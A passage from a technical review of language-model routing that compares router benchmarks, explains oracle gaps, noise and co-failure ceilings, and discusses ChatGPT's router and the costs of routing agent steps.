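| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

Fine-tuning and extra data work better together, probably because a model with over 100 million parameters needs many examples before it can learn anything new about routing. The routers still finished 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.38% without fine-tuning, using the larger data set and the larger embedding model. It used 750 neighbours per query, so it behaved more like clustering.

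An organisation would have to pay for about 2.5 million extra answers to gain that 1.24 points. The result fits the very slow rate of improvement that Somerstep and colleagues derived for the worst case. *The Routing Plateau* concludes that further progress may need information beyond the query, such as the beginning of a model's answer. The 21 methods did not include predictors that read a model's internal state, which use more than the text.

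### LLMRouterBench: strong pools and simple task tables

Li and colleagues' LLMRouterBench tests ten routers on newer models. One pool has 20 small models and the other has 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025. Between them they cover 21 datasets. From the published scores one can work out what a task table would gain if it used the best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight:

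| | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 flagship models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | Qwen3-8B, 69.2% | GPT-5, 65.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.2% | 68.8% |
| Where most of the gain comes from | Two coding datasets | SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems |

GPT-5 led or tied for the lead on seven of the ten flagship datasets, but on SWE-Bench it scored 15.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 34.6%. A user who knew only about the SWE-Bench result could get much of the available gain.

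The results suggest that the routers learned roughly which models do best on each kind of task. With the small models, the leading routers all scored about the same, close to the task table in the second row. On the 410 test queries that three or fewer of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, chose a model that answered correctly only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Replacing the large embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters made no significant difference, which is expected if the router mainly needs to distinguish mathematics from code.

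With the flagship models, the best routers improved on GPT-5's average accuracy by up to 4%, or roughly 2.6 points, slightly less than the hindsight task table's 3.2 points. Routing helped most with cost, saving up to 31.7% with accuracy at least equal to GPT-5's. The router accuracy gain and the saving both come from whichever setting of a router did best on the test results, which favors routers with many settings. Avengers-Pro, a clustering method with 101 settings, came closest to the best achievable combinations of price and accuracy. Some of its developers also built LLMRouterBench, though it also placed fourth in *The Routing Plateau*.

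Several routers failed to beat GPT-5, including the commercial one, OpenRouter's automatic router, which scored 24.7% below it. This shows that a router doesn't always improve quality, but it is weak evidence about how well routers predict which model will answer best. OpenRouter's router chose from its own larger pool, which included GPT-5, and it may have put more weight on price or speed than the test did.

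Li and colleagues also found that the oracle's score rose quickly when they added models to a very small pool and slowly after that. A pool of the models with the best average scores beat a random pool of the same size. A team that hasn't built a router yet would probably gain more from choosing a few good models than from a better prediction method.

### Routers that choose one model for nearly everything

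Routing can also fail through collapse, in which a router sends almost every query to the same model. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied routers that pick the model with the highest predicted score among those whose predicted cost is within a per-query budget. As the budget rose on RouterBench, the routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, though the oracle needed it for fewer than 20% of queries.

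A router that picks the model with the highest predicted accuracy within budget is likely to overspend. Suppose it gives GPT-4 an 82% chance of answering a simple question correctly and a small model 81%. If the budget allows both, it picks GPT-4, even if GPT-4 costs a hundred times as much. When both models would have answered correctly, this choice wastes money without improving accuracy.

The explanation has changed since the paper's first version, *When Routing Collapses* (2026), which blamed small prediction errors that reverse the order of two models. The November revision instead blames ties combined with a lasting preference for expensive models. Its remedy, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of models. If one model scored clearly higher on a query, training favours that model, and if the two scored about the same, it favours the cheaper. For a preferred model i and another model j, with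 router scores s, the training penalty is

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

which is close to zero when i already scores well above j and grows when the order is wrong.

Lai and colleagues measured the cost at which each router first matched the strongest model's accuracy, as a share of the cost of using that model for everything:

| Benchmark | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the rule for ties | Best rival |
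|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 89.1% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| MMR-Bench (text and images) | 87.8% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| MixInstruct | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| RouterEval | 77.8% | 78.8% | 87.2% |

On RouterBench, five of the seven existing routers never matched the strongest model at any budget, which supports the estimate that this pool leaves almost no accuracy to gain. EquiRouter did save money, but removing its rule for ties reduced the savings very little on three of the four benchmarks, so most of the savings there must come from the rest of the design. This weakens the case that ties are the main problem, or at least that this rule solves it.

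EquiRouter's reported cost saving over the strongest earlier router on RouterBench fell from 17% in the February version of the paper to 8.6% in the revision. *The Routing Plateau* tested EquiRouter independently and found no clear advantage in accuracy or in the trade-off between accuracy and cost.

Routers can also end up sending almost every query to the cheapest model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports on routers trained to pick the smallest adequate model for instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A model with two billion parameters was the right choice for 79.3% of the test queries. All three versions of the router chose it almost every time, so their 79.3% accuracy was no better than always choosing that model. Removing features of the query made no difference. On medical exam questions, the router got 39.2% right, while the oracle got about 83%.

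In both cases the router falls back on whichever choice was best on average in its training. An organisation can check for this by counting how often the router picks each model. If one model gets nearly every query, the organisation could use that model directly, without running a router.

*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noise in single right-or-wrong marks. Its method, CASLR, replaces each mark with the models' results across a cluster of similar queries, then trains a small text classifier on those results. The paper reports significant gains over other routers on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Smoothing is a sensible response to noisy marks, but ordinary clustering also averages over similar queries, and it finished level with the leaders in the 21-method comparison. Testing CASLR on the same five tables would show whether its classifier improves on clustering alone.

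### RouterArena: comparing whole products

A user who buys a router gets a model pool with it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, therefore let each router use its own pool and tested twelve of them on 8,400 queries from 44 subject categories. Their main score combines accuracy A with a cost score C, which runs from 1 for the cheapest model to 0 for the most expensive:

S = (1 + β)AC / (βA + C), with β = 0.1.

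The cost score falls by the same amount each time the price doubles. A router with 70% accuracy at $1 per thousand queries scores 0.674, and a router at $10 per thousand needs about 79% accuracy to match it.

In RouterArena's first results, one version of Song and colleagues' item-response router had the best score, but the same method came 18th of the 20 methods with a full set of results in *The Routing Plateau*. Nearest-neighbour routing ranked 11th of 12 on RouterArena and second in *The Routing Plateau*. Differences in the pools of models the routers could choose from probably explain much of this. On RouterArena, the nearest-neighbour router chose among RouterBench's 2023 models, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, so even a perfect prediction would have sent the query to an old model.

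Measuring each router against the best model in its own pool removes some of this effect. Most routers came close to that model's accuracy and cost, so they added little. CARROT and vLLM Semantic Router did better, cutting costs by about 35% while losing less than two points of accuracy. The worst router matched the accuracy of the best model in its pool at 378% of the cost. GPT-5, which has a built-in router, was the most accurate at every level of difficulty but cost much more than the others.

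Those standings are from 2025. By mid-2026, R2-Router was first on the RouterArena leaderboard, which RouteWorks publishes. One of R2-Router's developers also worked on RouterArena, but RouterArena's rules prohibit routers trained or tuned on its data. The leaderboard helps buyers compare finished products, but it can't show which prediction method is best, because a router can move up by adding a better or cheaper model.

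### What happens when someone rewords the query

A router should pick the same model when a query's wording changes but its meaning does not. Lu, Liu and colleagues paraphrased queries, changed their grammar, swapped in synonyms and added spelling mistakes, then counted how often each router still picked the same model. Consistency was low for both commercial and academic routers. The researchers suggest that several of the academic ones have this problem because their embeddings come from BERT, an older language model that is sensitive to surface changes. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, also describe routing ability as fragile.

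*When Is Routing Meaningful* treats this stability as one of two conditions for useful routing, the other being that the models in the pool behave differently. In its tests, nearest-neighbour routers gained accuracy from pools of specialists but became unstable when the wording changed, while routers that asked a language model to choose stayed stable. Nearest-neighbour routing may therefore be a poor choice where users phrase the same request in many ways, even though it does well in accuracy comparisons.

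Consistency is an imperfect measure, though. A fully collapsed router gets a perfect score because it always picks the same model. A changed choice is also often harmless. In *The Routing Plateau*, when two routers chose different models, exactly one of the models was right in only about 10% to 22% of cases, and each router won nearly equally often. If rewording has a similar effect, a router could change its choice on a third of queries with almost no change in average accuracy. The user might still notice, because the new model may cost more, take longer or answer in a different style. A more useful test would report the change in accuracy and cost after rewording, along with the share of choices that changed.

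## Theory: how much a prediction made before the answer could gain

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. Both fail on a quarter of the questions on average, so the oracle scores 75%. A router that must choose before either model answers averages 50% whatever rule it follows, because both models are equally likely to be right on every question. It therefore cannot close any of the 25-point oracle gap. With five such models the oracle scores 97%, and with ten it scores 99.9%, while the router stays at 50%.

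Now imagine two models that each get the same half of the questions right every time, with the two halves overlapping by chance. Their oracle also scores 75%, and a results table with one answer per question would look the same as for the first pair. But the differences between these models are consistent, so a router that learned to predict them could also score up to 75%. The routers in the previous section all scored well below the oracle, and how much routers could improve depends partly on which pair real models resemble more.

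### Three gains, each limiting the next

Shihab and colleagues distinguish three gains over the best single model, defined by these formulas. Here p* is the best single model's accuracy, E is an average over queries, and Z is the signal, meaning all the information the router has before it chooses a model.

| Gain | Formula |
|---|---|
| Oracle gap | P(at least one model is right) − p* |
| Foreseeable gain | E[maxₘ P(model m is right, given Z)] − p* |
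| Trained gain | accuracy of a trained router on new questions − p* |

The foreseeable gain is the improvement over the best single model from an ideal router, which picks the model with the highest true chance of success for each value of the signal. The gain is never negative, because always using the best single model is one of the router's options. It never exceeds the oracle gap, because the chance that at least one model is right is at least as high as the chance that any particular model is. A trained router that uses the same signal can't do better than the ideal one, and it can do worse than the best single model if it learns to pick weaker models.

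For a signal with a few fixed values, such as a task label, we can estimate the foreseeable gain from a results table by finding the best model for each value. The gain from using a query's full text is harder to estimate because almost every query is unique. If a router that uses the text performs poorly, a better method might still find a pattern it missed.

When models always give the same answer to the same question, the question's text completely determines which models will be right. The foreseeable gain from the text therefore equals the whole oracle gap in principle, but running the models may be the only way to extract that information. Theory sets no ceiling below the oracle gap for such a pool, and the practical limit is how much a router can learn from past queries.

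Shihab and colleagues tested this situation with eight small models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all of which gave repeatable answers. Their strongest router was a text classifier that they fine-tuned to predict each model's success:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Oracle gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 14.4% |
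| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 7.6% |

The router's gains on the four benchmarks amount to 4, 8, 3 and 7 questions out of 200 or 300. Shihab and colleagues conclude that strong routers beat the best single model, but their margins of error are too wide to establish this. After they allowed for having picked the best of eleven policies, the range for the router's gain included zero on all four benchmarks. Simpler routers sometimes did worse than the best single model. On GSM8K, for example, logistic regression scored 64.0%, two points below it.

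The oracle gaps are more certain. Even after allowing for the choice of the best model on the same questions, the lowest plausible gap was above zero on every benchmark, though it was only 1.6 points on ARC-Challenge. Repeatable answers rule out luck that changes from run to run, but a weak model may still guess the same option every time, right or wrong. If eight models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Three of the four benchmarks use such questions, so part of their gaps may come from lucky guesses that no router could have learned to predict.

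Stronger models don't make the gap easier to recover. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested four routers on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The oracle beat the best single model by 4.4 points. One router recovered about 9% of that gap, but its margin of error included a substantial loss. Two others did worse than the best single model, by 9% and 127% of the gap. The fourth, GPT-5 mini, read each query and a summary of every model's strengths. It chose the best single model every time, so it recovered none of the gap.

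### How much of the oracle gap is luck

Asking each model the same question many times gives an estimate of its chance of success, which helps to separate lasting differences from luck. Four studies have done this, with very different results:

| Study | Pool and questions | Answers per model | Gap to the oracle | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 11 small open models, GSM8K | 30 | 3.0 points | 0.4 |
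| September 2026 | 5 versions of one model, geometry | 16 | 11.3 points | about 9.6 |
| November 2026 | 3 larger open models, MATH-500 | 30 | 1.9 points | 0.6 |
| *The Routing Plateau* | 9 models, mixed questions | 10 | 14.3 points | 1.0 |

The gaps aren't fully comparable because three are measured from the best single model, while the one in *The Routing Plateau* is measured from the best router. The September study also counts a problem as solved if a model gets it right at least 10% of the time.

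The July study is by Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*. It first appeared as *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, the title under which *Resample or Reroute?* (2026) cites it. For each question, he compares the oracle with an informed choice, meaning the pick of someone who knows every model's exact chance of success but has not seen the answers. If p is a model's chance on one question, the two scores are

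informed choice = the largest p in the pool,

oracle = 1 − the product of (1 − p) over all models.

If one model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and another independently has a 50% chance, the informed choice scores 60% and the oracle scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. The 20-point gap comes from seeing the answers first, so no router that calls only one model can close it.

Averaged over all questions, the premium was 0.37 points on GSM8K, 3.54 on MATH-500 and 5.10 on GPQA Diamond. It came from a minority of questions, 13 of 500 on GSM8K and 73 of 198 on GPQA Diamond, where the models were less sure of their answers. Teng-Ruei Chen sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps answers fairly stable, so chat products that use higher temperatures might show larger premiums.

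The oracle formula assumes that the models' successes are independent. Without that assumption, knowing every model's exact chance of success is not enough to calculate the oracle's score. Two models that are each right half the time could always succeed together, which gives an oracle score of 50%, or never succeed together, which gives 100%. The informed choice scores 50% either way. In the stored answers, the oracle scores were within 0.3 points of those the formula gave, so independence was a good approximation.

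These premiums are probably too low, because a limited number of answers makes the informed choice look better than it is. Suppose eleven models all have a true chance of 50% on some question. With 30 answers each, the luckiest model will typically appear to have a chance of about 64%, and the informed choice will be scored at 64% instead of 50%. With only one answer per model, every estimated chance is 0 or 1, so the informed choice matches the oracle and the premium vanishes. On MATH-500, the estimated premium rose from zero with one answer to 2.4 points with five, 3.4 with twenty and 3.5 with thirty. An ordinary results table has only one answer per model and question, so it can't be used to measure how much of its oracle score is luck.

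For its November study, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and two Nvidia reasoning models, Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B. Nano alone scored 96.13%, the informed choice 97.40% and the oracle 97.99%. Routing could therefore add at most about 1.3 points. Even that is probably too high, because the same answers were used to pick the best model for each question and to score it. An oracle built from one answer per model would have scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 answers was kept.

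Asking Nano the same question three times gave almost exactly the same chance of at least one right answer as asking each of the three models once. The apparent advantage of using different models may therefore come from having three tries. With either approach, someone still has to identify the right answer.

In the September study, *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained one vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, so the five versions should have hardly any lasting differences. They then shuffled each test problem's marks among the versions, which preserves how hard the problem is but erases any difference between versions. The average oracle gap was still 9.6 points after shuffling, compared with 11.3 before. When they chose the best version for each problem using half the answers and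 scored it on the other half, the gap was 2.0 points.

The test Cakiroglu and colleagues used could have missed a modest real advantage, since in simulations it detected a true gap of about five points only half the time. It worked when the difference was large and predictable. When they artificially made one version better on problems with a certain feature, a router that looked at similar problems recovered 7.9 points of a 14.6-point gap. In a pool that mixed large and small versions, the test found real differences, but none of the routers gained anything.

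The same study gives a useful rule for how accurate a router must be. Let D be the share of questions on which the choice of model matters, L the oracle gap, and e the share of those questions on which the router picks a failing model. Then

router's gain = L − D × e.

In the geometry test, L was 11.3 points and D was 23.3, so a router had to choose correctly on about 52% of the problems counted in D to match the best single version. A router that chose correctly on 70% of them would gain about 4.3 points.

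Luck can't explain every oracle gap, though. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compares 21 models on 16 benchmarks and corrects for the lucky answers that inflate an oracle's score. After this correction, choosing the best model for each query still cut the error rate by 54% at the same cost. The paper's subtitle gives 82%, but that figure also includes choosing the best of several answers, which a router can't do before the models answer. The 54% relies on hindsight too, so it shows that lasting differences exist, but not that anyone can predict them.

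### Whether ten answers settle the matter

*The Routing Plateau* presents the strongest case that luck is unimportant in an ordinary pool. The study collected ten new answers from each of nine models on 5,000 queries and counted a model as correct on a query if most of its ten answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The paper concludes that noise in the correctness labels is not the main cause of either the gap to the oracle or the similar scores of the leading routers.

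This check removes flukes well. If nine models each had a 10% chance on a question, at least one would get it right 61% of the time in a single round of answers, but they would almost never be right in most of ten tries. The small fall in the oracle's score is therefore good evidence that rare successes contribute little to that score.

But marking a model by the majority of its answers does not remove the luck when the model is right about half the time. Suppose the two coin-flipping models each give eleven answers, to avoid ties. Each model still has an even chance of getting most of them right, so the oracle still scores 75% and the best possible router still scores 50%. The result is the same with 101 answers. With ten answers, the oracle would score 61% if ties counted as wrong and 86% if they counted as right.

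Majority marks can even make the problem worse. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly gets most of eleven answers right 92% of the time. Two such models would give an oracle score of 99%, compared with 91% from single answers, but a router that asks for one answer would still score 70%. The marks describe a majority vote over a model's answers, which is more accurate than the single answer a user would get. *The Routing Plateau* compares the new oracle score with the best router's old accuracy of 68.4%, without recalculating that accuracy from the majority marks, so the remaining gap of 13.3 points mixes two ways of scoring.

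Lee's rule that a model must be right in both runs has a similar weakness. It only reduced the number of questions that routing could improve from 31 to 29, but two models that answered by coin flip would still show a gap of 19 points under it.

How much of the 14-point gap is luck remains unknown. The researchers could find out by using five of the ten answers to choose the best model for each query and the other five to score it, as Cakiroglu and colleagues did. The existing evidence suggests that luck explains little of such a gap when models differ greatly in strength and most answers are stable, and most of it when the models are nearly identical.

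Marking errors can also distort the gap, and collecting more answers won't remove them. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* compares two ways of marking the same answers. On MMLU, the apparent gain from routing was 28.9 points with exact matching and 15.9 with judge models. On medical exam questions, it was 40.4 points with exact matching and 50.7 with judge models. Both differences are larger than any luck premium in the July or November study.

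### The ceiling set by questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of queries that every model in the pool gets wrong. Josef Chen uses it to set a ceiling on what any selection method can achieve:

accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

When every model is wrong, the method must choose a wrong answer. This happens on a share β of the queries, so the method's accuracy is at most 1 − β. The oracle reaches this ceiling because it chooses a right answer whenever there is one. The oracle gap is therefore the share of queries that the best single model gets wrong, minus β.

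The ceiling applies to routers, majority votes and cascades, because each returns an answer that one of the models wrote. It does not apply to a system that combines several answers into a new one, which could be right when all the originals are wrong. Nor does a β measured from one answer per model limit a system that asks again. The idea is older than language models, and Josef Chen credits earlier work by Kuncheva on combining classifiers. His contribution is to measure the rate on large pools of current models:

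| Questions | Models | Every model wrong | Best single model | Oracle | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier benchmarks combined | 15 | 16 of 480 (3.3%) | 92.3% | 96.7% | 4.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 85.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% | 11.2 points |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% | 9.6 points |
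| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 15.4 points |

A low β doesn't guarantee a large gain. The first two rows have almost the same β, but the oracle gap is nearly three times as large on MMLU-Pro because the best single model is further from the ceiling there. The counts are also small, so β is uncertain. For MATH-500, its 95% range is 3.0% to 8.1%.

Today's models may be able to answer the 17 questions on which all 67 models failed. In the November study, for each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, at least one of the three open models found the right answer at least once in 30 tries. Nemotron Nano averaged 96% there, and would have scored 94% on the 330 questions that Josef Chen used even if all of its errors had fallen among them. The best of his 67 models, a pool that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 83.6%. The difference probably comes from test conditions,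 such as the limit on answer length or the way a program extracts the final answer. Chen had already found one extraction fault that lowered a wordy model's score by 26 points, and marked all the answers again. The ceiling is mathematically sound, but the measured β depends on the test conditions as much as on the models.

The question format also affects how many questions no model answers correctly. Josef Chen gave the models 79 of the GPQA questions without their answer options and had five judge models mark the replies. Every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%). With the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly, since some model usually guesses right. The oracle gap hardly changed, at about 9 points with the options and 10 without, because the best single model's score also fell, from 91% to 77%.

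### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

People often judge whether a pool is worth combining by how strongly the models' errors correlate, taking two models at a time. A low average correlation is supposed to mean that the models fail on different questions. But pools with identical correlations can have different ceilings. Here are two pools of three models, A, B and C, each tested on four questions:

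| Question | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair of models shares exactly one error, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. For every question, at least one model in the first pool is right, so that pool's oracle scores 100%, while the second pool's oracle scores 75%. Calculations based on pairs therefore cannot distinguish the two pools. Josef Chen proves that the same limitation applies to any pool of three or more models, because β depends on all the models failing together.

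Josef Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations among the 67 models on MATH-500. It predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of questions, but they all failed on 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many. Letting every pair have its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. On the programming problems, the measured rate was about three times the prediction. These ratios are uncertain because every model failed on only a small number of the same questions. An earlier version of the analysis, which used an unsuitable measure of correlation, gave a ratio of 32 for MATH-500.

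His explanation is that a few questions defeat every model, whatever the reason. If a share π of questions is like this, and each of m models independently fails on a share a of the others, then

β = π + (1 − π) × aᵐ.

Suppose π is 5% and a is 20%. A single model then fails on 24% of questions, two models both fail on 8.8%, and three all fail on 5.8%. Five models all fail on 5.03%, and adding another sixty can't bring the rate below 5%. This fits the diminishing returns that Li and colleagues found when they added models. It also explains why predictions based on pairs get worse as a pool grows. In Josef Chen's data, the prediction was accurate for two models and became less accurate with each increase in pool size.

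Anyone with a results table can calculate β, the share of questions that every model got wrong, before deciding whether to build a router. Josef Chen recommends using the lowest plausible value of β, so that the estimate of the possible gain errs on the high side. For his four easier benchmarks, that value is 1.9%, so no selection method could score above 98.1%, which is 5.8 points more than the best single model. If those points would be worth less than the cost of running a router, there is no need to train one.

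A large possible gain is much weaker evidence in favour of a router, because this ceiling also counts answers that are right by luck. For the two coin-flipping models, β is 25% and the ceiling is 75%, although no router can score more than 50%. Teng-Ruei Chen's informed choice gives a lower ceiling for a router that calls one model, but estimating it requires many answers from every model to every question.

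## Routers in use and their costs

### The router in ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. The router came with GPT-5, which combined a fast model for most questions with a slower one that reasoned at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred and which answers were correct. This account comes from the company that sells the product, and it does not include how often the router chose well.

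William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that developers had been combining models since about 2018 and that outsiders could not rule out a router inside GPT-4.

GPT-5's router broke down on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). His list of fixes, reproduced by Willison (2025), included changing when the router switched to reasoning and telling users which model had answered.

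Many of the complaints had little to do with routing. OpenAI had retired several older models on the same day, and the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Samaa TV reported that within days OpenAI restored a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of free users who used a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7% after the new system launched, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%.

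OpenAI ended automatic switching for its free and $5-a-month Go plans in a release note dated December 11, 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. A WIRED article, reposted as *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users. Gizmodo read the change as a way to save money. Both explanations may be right, but neither is evidence that the router chose the wrong models. A router that correctly sends a hard question to the slower model can still lose a user who doesn't want to wait.

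Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, The Decoder reported. While GPT-5.5 was the current model, Instant could still pass a complex request to Thinking, according to OpenAI, and administrators of business workspaces could redirect such requests to a smaller reasoning model. By October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the Plus and Pro plans did not switch models automatically, except for safety. In the December version of that page, users set the amount of thinking with a slider, and only business customers have a setting that starts extra thinking automatically. One model answers at every level below the slider's top, so the user now chooses how long it thinks instead of which model answers.

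### Routers that developers can install or buy

Cloud companies also sell automatic model selection to developers. Amazon announced a preview in December 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Amazon's version chose between two models from the same family, and Amazon claimed savings of up to 30%. In LLMRouterBench, an outside test, OpenRouter's automatic router scored well below GPT-5 used alone.

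Some products called routers don't predict answer quality. LiteLLM, a widely known open-source example, spreads traffic across providers, enforces budgets and switches providers when one fails, none of which requires reading the query.

Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, tested LiteLLM and three other open-source routers on 290 tasks from RouterBench, BFCL (calls to software tools), tau2-bench (customer-service conversations for a shop) and WebArena (jobs in a web browser). Each router picked one model for a whole task or conversation. For RouterBench, they reused recorded answers. For the other benchmarks, they ran a cheap model (GPT-5.4 nano), a middle one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and a strong one (Claude Opus 4.8) three times on every task.

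| Policy | RouterBench, 60 tasks | BFCL, 30 tasks | tau2-bench, 100 tasks | WebArena, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurelio Semantic Router | 68.3% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 22.0% |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 40.0% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 15.0% |
| LiteLLM and RouteLLM | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| Always the cheap model | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| Always the middle model | 68.3% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
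| Always the strong model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| Best model for each task, in hindsight | 91.7% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 27.7% |

LiteLLM and RouteLLM sent every task to the cheap model. Aurelio, which had the best average rank of the four routers, sent nearly every task to the middle model, mostly because it could not match the query to any stored example and fell back on a default. It therefore ranked ahead of the others because the middle model performed better than the cheap one.

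The set-up explains some of this. Kumar and Saminathan gave Aurelio only three example phrases for each price level, and they ran RouteLLM with its default threshold, which nobody had calibrated for the two models they used. The test shows the risk of installing a router without adjusting its settings, and an engineer who tuned either router could probably do better.

Only vLLM's router varied its choices much, and for that router Kumar and Saminathan ran a check that any buyer can copy. On tau2-bench it sent 36% of conversations to the cheap model, 44% to the middle one and 20% to the strong one. Handing out the models at random in those proportions would succeed

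0.36 × 54.3% + 0.44 × 81.0% + 0.20 × 79.7% = 71.1%

of the time. The router scored 73.0%, so reading the conversations added at most about two points, which is within chance. On BFCL it scored five points below random assignment, also within chance. Only on WebArena was the evidence strong enough to show that the router and random assignment were within five points of each other. The other tests were too small to rule out a useful gain.

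### Why agents are harder to route

An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, such as reading files, running a program and editing code. Each step is a separate call to a model, so a router could in principle send a file lookup to a cheap model and a code edit to a strong one.

Learning which steps of a job are easy takes far more data than learning which single questions are easy. The model chosen at one step changes what the next step looks like, so testing every combination of 11 models on an eight-step job would take 11⁸, or about 214 million, runs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, avoid this by starting from a job that a strong model completed. They go through the steps in order, switching each to a cheaper model and keeping the switch if the whole job still succeeds without extra steps. This gave them 970 steps from 520 tasks, with each step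 labelled with the cheapest of four price levels that was good enough.

They then ran routers live on 100 software problems:

| Policy | Problems solved | Bill for model use |
|---|---|---|
| Router trained on the labelled steps | 75 | $25.66 |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 75 | $55.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 for every step | 74 | $54.73 |
| Rule-based router | 73 | $172.56 |

The trained router cut the cost by 53% with practically no change in the number of problems solved. The router is simple and uses an embedding of the user's latest request and a few facts such as the number of messages so far. But no run in the comparison used a cheaper model for every step, and in Kumar and Saminathan's tests the middle model usually matched the strong one, so some of the saving might be possible without a router. The 100 problems also came from only two Python projects, and Yang and colleagues did not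 choose them at random.

The step labels were a poor guide to whether a job succeeds. By the labels, the rule-based router chose a strong enough model for 88% of all steps, but it chose too weak a model at least once in 39 of 40 coding jobs. Under this scoring, a job fails if any step gets too weak a model, so small error rates add up. A router that is right on 95% of steps gets through eight steps without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. In the live test, however, the same kind of router solved 73 of 100 problems. Agents can evidently recover from a weak step or finish the job another way, which is a good reason to judge a router on completed jobs.

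Switching models also costs money directly. Providers store the conversation text a model has already processed and charge much less to reread it, but each model needs its own stored copy. In the price list that Yang and colleagues use for their strongest level, storing text costs 12.5 times as much as rereading it. Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of context, and rereading them with the strong model costs 5 cents. Storing them for a model at a tenth of the price would cost 6.25 cents, so switching to that model for a single step saves money only if its output costs over 1.25 cents less. The strong model's copy expires after about five minutes, and if that happens before the agent switches back, storing the context again costs 62.5 cents.

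A router can therefore cost more than the model it was meant to replace, as the rule-based one did. Using one model for the whole job avoids these charges but loses any savings on the easy steps.

### Paying for the results table

Training a router requires running the models and marking their answers. In *LLMRouter*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 4,767 queries for 18 models, which required nearly 86,000 answers. They report that trained routers scored 14.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best fixed model, a much larger gain than in most of the earlier comparisons. Their queries range from school arithmetic to video and long conversation histories, and the largest model did only moderately well on them, so there was more to gain from choosing between models. A task table might capture a good part of that gain.

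The table also becomes less useful as the pool of models changes. In September, Jin (2026) reported in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14. Records of a retired model's answers don't help in choosing among its successors. Price changes have a similar effect, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels would need replacing if a cheap and very capable model appeared.

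Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, put these costs into one formula:

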